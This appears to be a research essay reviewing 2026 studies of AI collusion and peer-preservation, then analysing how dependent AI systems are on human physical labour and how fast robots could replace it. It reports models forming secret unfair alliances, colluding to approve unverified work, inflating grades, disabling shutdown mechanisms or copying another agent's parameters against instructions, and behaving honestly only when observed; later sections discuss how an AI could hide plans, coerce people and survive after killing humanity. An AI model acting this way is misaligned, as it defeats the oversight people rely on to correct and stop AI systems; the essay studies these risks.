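The investigation gives some evidence about whether one AI will report another's misconduct. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private software project under a harmless-looking description, and the reviewing AI did not make clear that this was deceptive.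 A second reviewing AI suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The investigators saw no sign that either reviewer was deliberately covering up, but they could not rule it out. Poor judgement would explain the result just as well, and the reviewers also made many ordinary mistakes. For people who rely on AIs to monitor other AIs, a reviewer biased in favour of the AI it checks may be nearly as bad as one that colludes with it. A model from another developer, like the one that helped Hugging Face trace the attack, might be more detached.

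### Alliances between models from different developers

Several experiments have mixed models from different companies. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models an advantage in two four-player games, one about bluffing at cards and the other about harvesting apples while keeping a shared river clean. The advantage was either a private channel to one other player or secret hints for the two of them. They told the models that the advantage was secret and unfair to the other players. A model that accepted had to name a partner, and the alliance took effect only if the partner agreed.

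Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. Claude's refusals also prevented other models from forming alliances, because they often chose it as their partner. When offered the secret hints, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Claude 97 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 named it 95 percent of the time, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers of hints and 5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance.

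One uncooperative model blocked most of the plots that involved it, which is close to what supporters of a multipolar world hope for. But a rejected model could easily get around this by asking another player. Claude's refusal also depended on the wording. When the offer did not mention unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time. It had also refused tools that were openly available to every player, so its original refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

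When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling the models to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, although it still accepted every private channel. The victims in these games were other AI players, and a model may reasonably treat secret alliances as part of a game about bluffing. The researchers tested how alliances affected scores only with four small open-weight models. In those tests, the allies coordinated against the other players and created lasting gaps in the scores.

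*Colosseum* (2026), a study of collusion in teams of AI agents that are meant to cooperate, gave two agents a secret channel without suggesting that they misuse it. The pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team in 58 percent of the models tested, compared with 79 percent when the researchers prompted them to collude. The 58 percent figure is weak evidence of collusion, because about half of the models would show a gain if the pair's advantage varied at random around zero. An AI judge's ratings are more worrying. They rose noticeably for 79 percent of the models in the prompted case but only 11 percent in the unprompted one, so any collusion that arose without prompting was much harder to detect.

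Cahyono (2026) studied whether collusion lasts once it has begun, in *Sticky Collusion*. Two agents checked each other's software work and were allowed to approve it only after seeing a complete log. The logs were always too large for the channel between them, so the rule required them to reject everything. But they earned points for correct verdicts, and the work was usually sound, so they could earn more by approving it from a summary alone. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents approved work this way.

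After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono told the agents there would be no more rewards. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, still colluded in 56 percent of the following rounds, pairs of Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 97 percent, and pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 100 percent. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time.

The effect of replacing one agent depended on the reward. When the reward had stopped, a newcomer running the same model never approved unverified work, while its partner still did so in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. The two agents had identical parameters but behaved differently because only the partner remembered the earlier rounds. An AI trying to predict another from its parameters would therefore also need to see its memory.

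If the reward continued, collusion usually returned even when the newcomer came from another developer, re-forming within five rounds in 69 of 90 such runs. The newcomer did not need to share its partner's goals or trust it, because the same reward encouraged both to behave in the same way. Rivalry between developers gives little protection against this kind of collusion if they all reward their models in similar ways.

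"Collusion" is a strong word for what these agents did. They relaxed an unworkable rule, mostly approved good work and harmed nobody. When Cahyono told them that full logs would now fit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they were apparently not covering for each other. An AI that helped its partner because they shared a plan would presumably have approved the faulty work.

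### Protecting other AIs from shutdown

A tendency to protect other AIs could make it harder for people to stop a plot after discovering it. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another agent, a behaviour they called *peer-preservation*. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes an independent attempt to repeat their main results with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

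In some of the scenarios, a model grades another agent's work, and a low grade means that people will shut that agent down. In others, the model manages files, including the other agent's parameters, on a server that will soon close. Models sometimes inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the parameters to another machine against instructions. They did so more often when records described the other agent as a trustworthy colleague. The replication found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios but could not confirm its size. Its rates for Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points.

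In the most useful variation, the researchers repeated some of the tests on four models with a human employee in place of the AI, so that a low grade would get the person fired. The models bent the rules about as much for the human as for the AI. That suggests a general reluctance to harm a colleague, perhaps learned from human writing, more than solidarity among AIs. The tests varied the colleague's record and whether the colleague was human, but not which company had made the AI, so they don't show whether a model would protect a competitor's AI as readily as its own developer's.

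Later training may also change the form of the behaviour without removing it. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, the total rate across the four kinds of misbehaviour stayed roughly constant through three stages of training, but copying parameters became less common and behaving honestly only under observation became more common. If larger models respond the same way, developers who train against the visible forms of mutual protection could end up with AIs that protect one another mainly when nobody is watching.

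## How much human physical work AI systems depend on

Even if an AI trusted its successor and had settled its conflicts with rival AIs, it would still run on machines that people power, cool and repair. How long it could operate without those people depends on which of them stopped work. A data centre shuts down as soon as its electricity and backup supplies fail, but the loss of a chip factory might not affect it for years.

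### From the power station to the mine

Electricity is the most urgent need. Software already does much of the balancing of supply and demand on a grid, but people run the power stations. AI Impacts points out that the system has many parts that can break, and that someone has to make the replacements. People also supply the fuel. Gas-fired stations mostly burn gas as it arrives by pipeline, coal stations keep a stockpile, and nuclear reactors can run for a year or more between refuellings. If everyone stopped work at once, large parts of most grids would probably fail within days or weeks, as small faults accumulated and safety systems shut stations down. Diesel generators could then power a data centre only until their fuel ran out. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might last much longer.

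Cooling is nearly as urgent, because an overheated server soon shuts down. Pumps and fans run automatically, but people clean and repair them. Heat may also gradually damage GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that run most large AI models. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical analysis of GPU failures in the Titan supercomputer, uses cabinet location as a stand-in for temperature and finds that GPUs survived better in some locations than in others.

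When a server breaks, software now does much of the diagnosis and people do the manual work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes a system Google uses in more than 50 clusters of AI machines. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline and tests it for hours. An AI model then identifies which of the machine's more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty and generates instructions for a technician, which may be as simple as unplugging a part and plugging it back in. The machine goes back for more tests, and if too many rounds of repair fail, expert technicians take over the diagnosis. The model has cut downtime by 18 percent on Google's GPU machines.

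Operators would notice within hours if the technicians disappeared. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 15 to 18 minutes, and one faulty machine can halt all the others working on the same training task, so operators keep spares. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs would need about 480 spare machines, less than half a percent of its total, if technicians replaced each broken one within a day. Without technicians, the spares would run out in about a day. The cluster could keep running after that, but with fewer and fewer machines.

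Some failures can be fixed without a technician. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites data showing that restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures at ByteDance, and that restarting fixed 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Meta's engineers report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions to one recurring training job, and that automation often handled the restart well. People often had to investigate numerical errors themselves, but an AI could presumably learn to do that sooner than it could learn to swap a memory module.

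Chip factories are further back in the supply chain. Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work there and that the factories still need people mainly because equipment breaks, though he says he doesn't know the industry well. The factories depend on specialised mines for very pure quartz, on companies that turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and on the makers of lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto the wafers. According to AI Impacts, each step has only a few key suppliers, spread around the world. A chip factory might stop soon after its staff left, but the loss would affect an AI only as its existing chips wore out, and losing the equipment makers would affect it later still.

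Mining and transport involve many scattered manual jobs. In an earlier article for his newsletter Understanding AI, Lee wrote that few if any robots had the agility to fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. If a mine closed, factories could keep running until they had used up their stocks. A halt in transport would cause problems much sooner, because trucks and ships also deliver fuel and spare parts.

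### How long the chips would last

Suppose the power stayed on but all repair and replacement stopped. If a fraction f of the working chips failed each year, the share still working after n years would be

(1 − f)^n

AI Impacts gives GPUs a lifetime of five to seven years, but published failure rates vary widely, partly because they count different things. DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* covers 54 days in which Meta trained a model on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times and faults in their memory did so 72 times, equivalent to about 9 percent of GPUs a year. Epoch AI counts all 419 interruptions in the same run, whatever their cause, and arrives at one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a GPU has about a 16 percent chance of failing in a year.

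*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher figures from IBM, whose hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, often badly enough that the manufacturer had to repair it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes 0.3 failures per GPU per year because Titan's GPUs lasted an average of about 2.8 years before failing. That is hard to reconcile with the data in *SSH-Net*, where only 4,220 of 19,319 Titan GPUs failed during nearly seven years of records. The 2.8-year average may cover only the GPUs that failed, in which case the assumed rate is too high.

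Many chips seem to stay useful beyond the three years or so that data centres usually keep them. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand GPUs of a type released in 2018 and ran it for a year. They warn that used GPUs can fail more often than new ones, so they stress-tested theirs beforehand, threw out the weak ones and kept 10 percent extra.

| Source of the failure rate | Chance of failure in a year | Share working after five years |
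|---|---|---|
| Meta, GPU and memory faults only | 9% | 62% |
| Meta, all interruptions | 16% | 42% |
| IBM, 2% a month | 22% | 30% |
| Titan, as *GATE* assumes | 26% | 22% |
| IBM, 5% a month | 46% | 5% |

Most of these rates probably overstate permanent losses, since a restart or a replacement cable fixes many failures. But the formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which is unlikely to stay true for long.

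A bigger problem for an AI that cannot do physical work is that one failed part can also put working GPUs out of use. One machine may hold eight GPUs, and Wen and colleagues note that the whole machine stops working when a component fails. If 9 percent of GPUs failed each year, only about 47 percent of eight-GPU machines would still have all their GPUs working after one year, and about 2 percent after five. Most of the GPUs would still work, but somebody would have to move them into working machines, unless the AI found a way to run machines with GPUs missing.

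An AI could make up for some of the losses with better software. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might at first multiply by training smaller versions of themselves or making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. If they doubled their efficiency over five years while losing 38 percent of their chips, they could run about a quarter more copies than at the start. Better software would not help in a power cut, which would probably come long before the chips wore out.

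### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee doubts that an AI with enough robots could take over the factories. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of the lost expertise would be *tacit knowledge*, which is not in any manual. For example, one person in Taiwan may know which settings prevent a certain fault on a particular machine. AI Impacts adds that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. Good robot hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still find skilled work hard to learn.

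Cotra replies that AI systems will already have learned much of this know-how on the job, because companies can make money by automating what the Taiwanese worker does. Cotra also argues that AI systems may become so good at learning that they don't need this know-how. They could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Google's repair system is a small example of Cotra's first reply. It learns from faults that experts have labelled and from records of past repairs, which include the test results, what the technician did next and whether the machine then passed. It now finds more than 95 percent of faulty parts, and more than 95 percent of the parts it flags are faulty. Some of what it learned on older machines applies to new types, so Google can start using it on them up to four months sooner. But experts still need many months to label the faults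 of each new type, and the system learns which part to replace, not how to replace it. Know-how that isn't recorded, such as how a badly seated connector feels, would be harder to learn this way.

A LessWrong commenter on the AI Impacts argument, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, doubts that there is any human know-how an AI couldn't acquire if it could see and handle things at least as well as people. That may be true, but Lee's argument is about how long the AI would take to recover the knowledge, and its chips would be failing in the meantime.

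Even so, a large stock of chips would give an AI a lot of time. When Epoch AI made its estimate, four technology companies already had computing power equal to more than two million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. If 16 percent failed each year, about 3 percent, or roughly 60,000 GPUs, would still work after twenty years. That is more than three times as many as Meta used in its training run. An AI that could keep its power on and salvage parts might therefore survive a twenty-year restart, though with far fewer copies than it began with.

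### How many people an AI population needs

An AI population that is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense would need none of these workers, because it could keep running and copying itself if everyone died. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing all the humans from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. Combine harvesters, for example, have made farmers far more productive but would sit idle without them.

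Cotra uses *adequacy* for the point where machines can barely keep a sector going by themselves. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people, and at *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output. For self-sufficiency, the relevant sector is the whole chain that builds and powers AI systems. An AI population could be self-sufficient soon after that chain reached adequacy, while human workers still made it much more productive. The AI population could then survive human extinction, but output would fall sharply.

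In her debate with Lee, Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, based on how many people an AI population needs and whether those people need special skills. In her most extreme case, an AI population might depend on only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. A reader of Understanding AI says something similar already happens in Amazon warehouses, where workers take items off shelves and pack them as a machine directs.

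Lee agrees that such an arrangement is possible in principle, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra clarifies that she imagines a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagrees, arguing that even if robots did 99 percent of a job, somebody would have to be there for the rest, and the jobs are all over the world. If the AI needed a resource from a mine in Chile, for example, it would need a person at that mine. He isn't sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

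Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but neither gives a calculation. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain that AIs depend on, including its people, machines and power stations, and to track how many humans "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". She thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal, because an AI might coerce or persuade a thousand people to help it. Nobody seems to have published such a count since.

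Anyone who tries to count the workers AI systems depend on will have to decide whom to include. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A technician who replaces servers needs food, a road to work and a doctor, so a full count might include most of an industrial society. A narrower count might include only the people whose work an AI could neither replace nor do without.

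The answer also depends on how many AI systems people are supporting. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates how much text OpenAI's computers could generate in a day, then divides that by the amount of text an AI would need to generate to do one person's daily work. Its median estimate, which is very uncertain, is seven million digital workers. If Cotra's guess is right, the human workforce behind AI may be roughly as large as the AI workforce. But a smaller AI population would not need proportionally fewer people, because a chip factory needs much the same range of suppliers whether it makes a thousand chips or a million.

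The number of workers needed depends even more on how long the AIs have to keep running. An AI population that only had to run for five years could use existing chips, so it would need people for power, cooling and repair but few or none for making chips. "Tens of millions" of workers may be a fair guess for keeping today's AI industry going indefinitely, but it may be much too high for keeping a smaller AI population running for a few years.

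### What machines would have to do instead

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies, in five domains, that AI systems would need to replace all this human work. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, developed the list in conversation with ChatGPT, adding his own knowledge.

| Domain | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Self-repair; self-diagnosis; manufacturing and replacement; spare parts and materials; robustness and security; physical protection; self-replication |
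| Resources | Energy supply; energy efficiency; finding and securing materials |
| Sensing | Recognising objects and events; advanced sensors |
| Learning | Evolutionary computing; self-supervised learning; reinforcement learning; transfer learning |
| Cooperation | Communication networks; communication between agents; judgement by human ethical norms; judgement by AI ethical norms; building new norms |

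The domains are at very different stages. AI developers already use all four learning methods, and Google's repair system is a partial example of self-diagnosis. Self-replication, which would include building new chips with no human help, is far less advanced. Counting how many of the listed technologies exist would be a poor measure of how close AI is to self-sufficiency, because one missing item, such as energy supply, could prevent it.

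Yamakawa also had chatbots rate how hard each technology would be to achieve. In four of five trials, they judged that human help would make the work easier. Two of those trials suggested that AI systems alone on Earth would need a century or more for many of the technologies, and the other two suggested several decades to a century for most. In the fifth trial, Google's Gemini rated the task easiest for AI systems alone in space. Yamakawa warns against relying heavily on these predictions. The list is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast, because the ratings reflect what chatbots had read by 2023 and 2024 more than how long the work would take.

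### Whether an AI that killed everyone would doom itself

In *AGI Ruin*, a widely read essay from 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that in a society like today's, the AI probably wouldn't survive either, because the people who ran the power grid and made its chips would be gone.

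The AI might believe that it could learn to do their work, but unless it had tested itself on every step, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Testing would be hard to hide. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. In the comments on his Understanding AI article, Lee similarly argues that a secret weapons factory would be hard to hide, because almost anywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, local officials will want to meet whoever is in charge, and some of the workers will report anything suspicious.

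This protection would weaken if companies automated the chain themselves. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to do so as soon as AI can handle the work, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. People would then see robot-run chip factories as a selling point rather than a warning sign. An AI with hidden plans could also watch its owners test the skills it needed.

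Critics in the LessWrong discussion object that AI Impacts assumes a brilliant AI would follow a stupid plan. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone in an instant would probably see that it needed people, and would make itself independent first. It might also keep some people alive to do the work, or find a much simpler way to make its own hardware. Another commenter complains that AI Impacts misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. These critics accept that an AI could not safely kill everyone today, but dispute how long that will remain true, which AI Impacts does not try to estimate.

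The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its future. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI without long-term goals might not mind dying, but replies that it would also have less reason to seize control of everything. This reply doesn't cover an AI that wants power but plans badly. One participant in the discussion imagines a fairly weak system that imitates a villainous AI from fiction and seizes enough computers and power supplies to cause a disaster. Eventually the system fails too, because nobody answers when it calls the people who used to maintain it.

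## How quickly machines could replace that work

In the debate with Lee, Cotra says that AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient, needing no human labour, within ten years, and possibly sooner. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about how intelligent AI will become than you would guess from these numbers. Cotra expects large gains in general intelligence, with companies automating physical and mental work at the same time. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doesn't think it would have enough robot bodies by then.

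### Brains, hands and repairs

Cotra leans toward the view that today's humanoid robots are of little use because of bad AI rather than bad bodies. She thinks bad AI was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make robots useful soon after it arrived, because companies could install it on machines they had already built.

The history of remote control gives her some support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Crude equipment can evidently do skilled work when it is controlled well. But people chose those jobs to suit the equipment and maintained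 it themselves, so these cases don't show that such machines could do every job in a mine or a chip factory.

Lee thinks the hand is a serious problem in itself. A robot can dance, which is mostly physics, but it has to apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Collier, the chair, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so they lack the data to train a robot. The usual reply is that driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes, and robot hands might combine several imperfect sensors in the same way.

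Lee also worries about durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal from minor injuries such as a cut finger. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

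For most jobs, a simpler machine is a more sensible purchase than a humanoid robot. It can do 90 percent of the task if a person puts the box of parts next to it. Lee expects this division of labour to last, so production could grow enormously while people remained essential. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the jobs left to people, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because they had trained on a broad range of text.

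Lee also cites as evidence two technologies that spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need too much upkeep for such a low-margin business. Ten years ago, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had software that handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining cases would take. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee thinks it will need years to replace most taxis.

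Collier objected that there is far more money in automating chip factories than in delivering lunch. Cotra agreed, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make. Lee wasn't sure that a factory would produce much more without its workers, though he accepted that building more factories would be profitable.

Tesla's driverless taxi service has grown quickly but remains small. Its taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles by October, after an eightfold rise in one quarter, according to company figures in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). The service ran in only six American metropolitan areas and was still far from large-scale use, according to *Tesla avvia la produzione di Optimus a Fremont* (2026). Lee could cite the service's small size, and Cotra could cite its growth rate.

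### What humanoid robots were doing in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to the newest count, by the market-research firm Counterpoint (ITHome, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 in all of 2025.

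These figures are rough. Counterpoint counts 22,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026, while another firm counts 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Manufacturers also disagree on what a humanoid is. The Chinese company Unitree complains that its rival AgiBot classes robots with a human-looking torso on wheels as humanoids.

Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Shipments have roughly tripled in a year, which seems to be such a rise, but few of the robots are replacing workers. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year: 33.6 percent went to entertainment, 27 percent to research and data collection, 19 percent to guiding people in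 public places, 12.8 percent (about 2,800 robots) to manufacturing, and 4.9 percent to logistics. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places like theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still mostly running trials.

China made 794,781 industrial robots in nine months, 29 percent more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026). That is about twenty for every humanoid shipped worldwide. Factories are mostly buying the specialised machines that Lee expects will keep working alongside people, although humanoid shipments are growing faster from a tiny base.

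Humanoid robot prices have fallen much faster than production costs. *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (ECNS, 2026) quotes Unitree's prospectus, which gives an average selling price of 593,000 yuan in 2023 and 167,000 yuan (about $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025, a drop of 72 percent. Over the same period, the average production cost fell by only 15 percent, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan. Unitree was mostly accepting smaller margins or selling more of its cheaper models, and neither can go on for long without lower costs. Even so, $25,000 is less than a year's wages for many factory workers in rich countries, so price is probably no longer the main obstacle.

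How long robots last before wearing out may be a bigger obstacle to replacing human workers. Elon Musk told investors that Tesla still had to improve some components of its Optimus humanoid so that wear would not disable it after a short time, according to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026). He also said that the hands were difficult and that the AI was not ready for open-ended tasks. Tesla began producing Optimus at its Fremont factory in October. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla called these its first production-quality robots in its shareholder letter, but the company has not disclosed how many it has made. These robots will practise tasks and collect training data before they do any factory work.

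Musk has an incentive to make Optimus sound finished, so these admissions are better evidence than his target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. In another call, which AllMind transcribed, he said that when a 70-kilogram robot breaks down, somebody has to "carry it out like a body".

There has been more progress on controlling robots. Binder reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating them remotely. Denain and Rivière add that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which suggests good software can make up for poor hands. In some electronics and car-parts factories, AgiBot's wheeled robots load and unload machines and do assembly work. The shipment reports don't give the number of hours such a robot works before a person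 has to help or repair it, which is the figure that would matter most to the Cotra–Lee debate.

Wang Xingxing, chairman of Unitree, which sells robots, now thinks a breakthrough could come within one to three years, though he once said it might take ten, according to UDN's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* (2026). A Reuters report in The Standard, *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, says that the technology has yet to prove commercially viable and that Chinese regulators are examining whether robot makers' revenue from state-backed projects reflects real demand.

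### How long it takes to build enough robots

Cotra suggested in the debate that once robots are good enough, forecasters should simply extrapolate their production, as they do for solar panels. Suppose factories make N robots in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they have made

N × (2^n − 1)

Starting from 10,000 robots, the total built passes 10 million after ten years and 1 billion after seventeen. If each robot lasts only one year, the ones still working are those built in the past year. They make up about half of the total, so the number of working robots reaches each milestone only about a year later.

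While production is doubling, a short working life delays the build-up of working robots only a little, unless it is extremely short. If robots lasted one week, as in Lee's example of an elbow motor that grinds down, the working stock would lag by another five or six years. Short lives also greatly increase the number of replacements needed once growth stops. To keep a billion robots working, factories would have to make a billion a year if each lasted one year, but only 100 million if each lasted ten.

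A more current starting point is about 54,000 robots in 2026, assuming the fourth quarter matches the third. The date then depends mostly on the growth rate.

| Growth in yearly output | Output in 2030 | Total made passes 10 million | Total made passes 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 0.2 million | 2038 | 2051 |
| Doubles every year | 0.9 million | 2033 | 2040 |
| Triples every year | 4.4 million | 2031 | 2035 |
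| Doubles every six months | 13.8 million | 2030 | 2033 |

Humanoid output has recently grown at a rate between those in the last two rows. Denain and Rivière warn against extrapolating this rate, because going from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing. The market researchers that WAM cites expect shipments of 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of about 70 percent a year until then.

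Denain and Rivière also ask what factories could physically produce if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. One comparison is American fighter plane production in the Second World War, which went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world now makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry used any.

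They conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. The bottom row of the table is therefore close to the limit of what they consider possible, even with a huge surge in demand. Their estimates assume that people run the expansion, and don't account for robots helping to build robots.

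Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model that possibility separately. Let r be the number of new robots that each working robot produces in a year, and δ the share of robots that wear out each year. While the population is small, it can sustain its own growth only if

r / δ > 1

Suppose each robot contributes enough work to make half a new robot a year, so r is 0.5. If robots last one year, δ is 1 and r/δ is 0.5, so the population shrinks unless people keep adding to it. If they last four years, δ is 0.25 and r/δ is 2, so the population doubles in just under three years. In the full model, r can also change as the robot population grows.

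Durability therefore matters much more for self-sufficiency than the extrapolation suggests. If people run the factories, short robot lifespans delay reaching a given number of robots by a year or so, but robots that have to build their own replacements can wear out too fast to ever sustain their population.

### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all physical work, the supply of human workers would no longer limit production. Machines could build factories that build more machines, and output might grow faster and faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes this in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and eventually very small machines replace the robots.

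One of its estimates begins with how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in about five months, and its owner could then buy another.

That calculation is too simple, as the essay acknowledges. The $100,000 price assumes that factories spread the cost of their buildings over many years, which they couldn't do if output doubled every few months. Building quickly also costs more than building slowly. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, though replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI labour might bring it back to a year or less. The essay later uses a figure of about one year, but its summary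 says that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses a similar calculation, doubling times of months are possible.

Binder reaches about the same answer by a better method. Binder starts with US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium. Binder then uses John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. If machines replaced workers and production methods stayed as they were in 2017, Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

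Getting started would take longer because today's economy makes few robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

*The Industrial Explosion* also estimates how fast production could eventually grow. Sunlight could power perhaps 10^14 robots, a billion times the number of humanoids that had been made when the paper appeared. If production became faster with experience at rates like those in other industries, the doubling time might fall to a few days, or to a few hours on the median assumption. The most aggressive assumption gives a doubling time of less than a second. No factory could achieve that, which is a good reason not to trust the method so far beyond the data.

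Several objections apply even to the first doublings. A commenter points out that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect as much energy as it took to make, so a factory that ran only on solar power could not double faster than that. Others reply that better technology could shorten the time, citing duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in about two days on sunlight alone. The objection holds up fairly well with current technology, and Binder himself expects doubling times closer to two years than one in an economy without fossil fuels.

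Another objection is that people consume about 80 percent of what they produce, leaving only about 20 percent for expansion. One of the essay's defenders concedes that the economy would take five times as long to double if this continued. Binder replies that people invest so little today because extra factories would have no workers, and that competition between countries would raise the share invested. He calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if half of output went into expansion.

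A more basic doubt is whether cheap mental labour would lead to cheap physical labour at all. Many tasks that people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which a physical task takes ten million times as much computing as a mental one. If computing power grew by 22 percent a year, AI would automate the mental task after about 11 years and the physical one after about 92. These figures are illustrative, and the gap depends heavily on them. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years instead of about 80.

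Some tasks might also resist automation for a long time. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because if people had to do only one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about how fast the economy could grow, but an AI trying to survive without people would still need the twentieth task done, and production would stop if nobody did it. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way before AI was self-sufficient.

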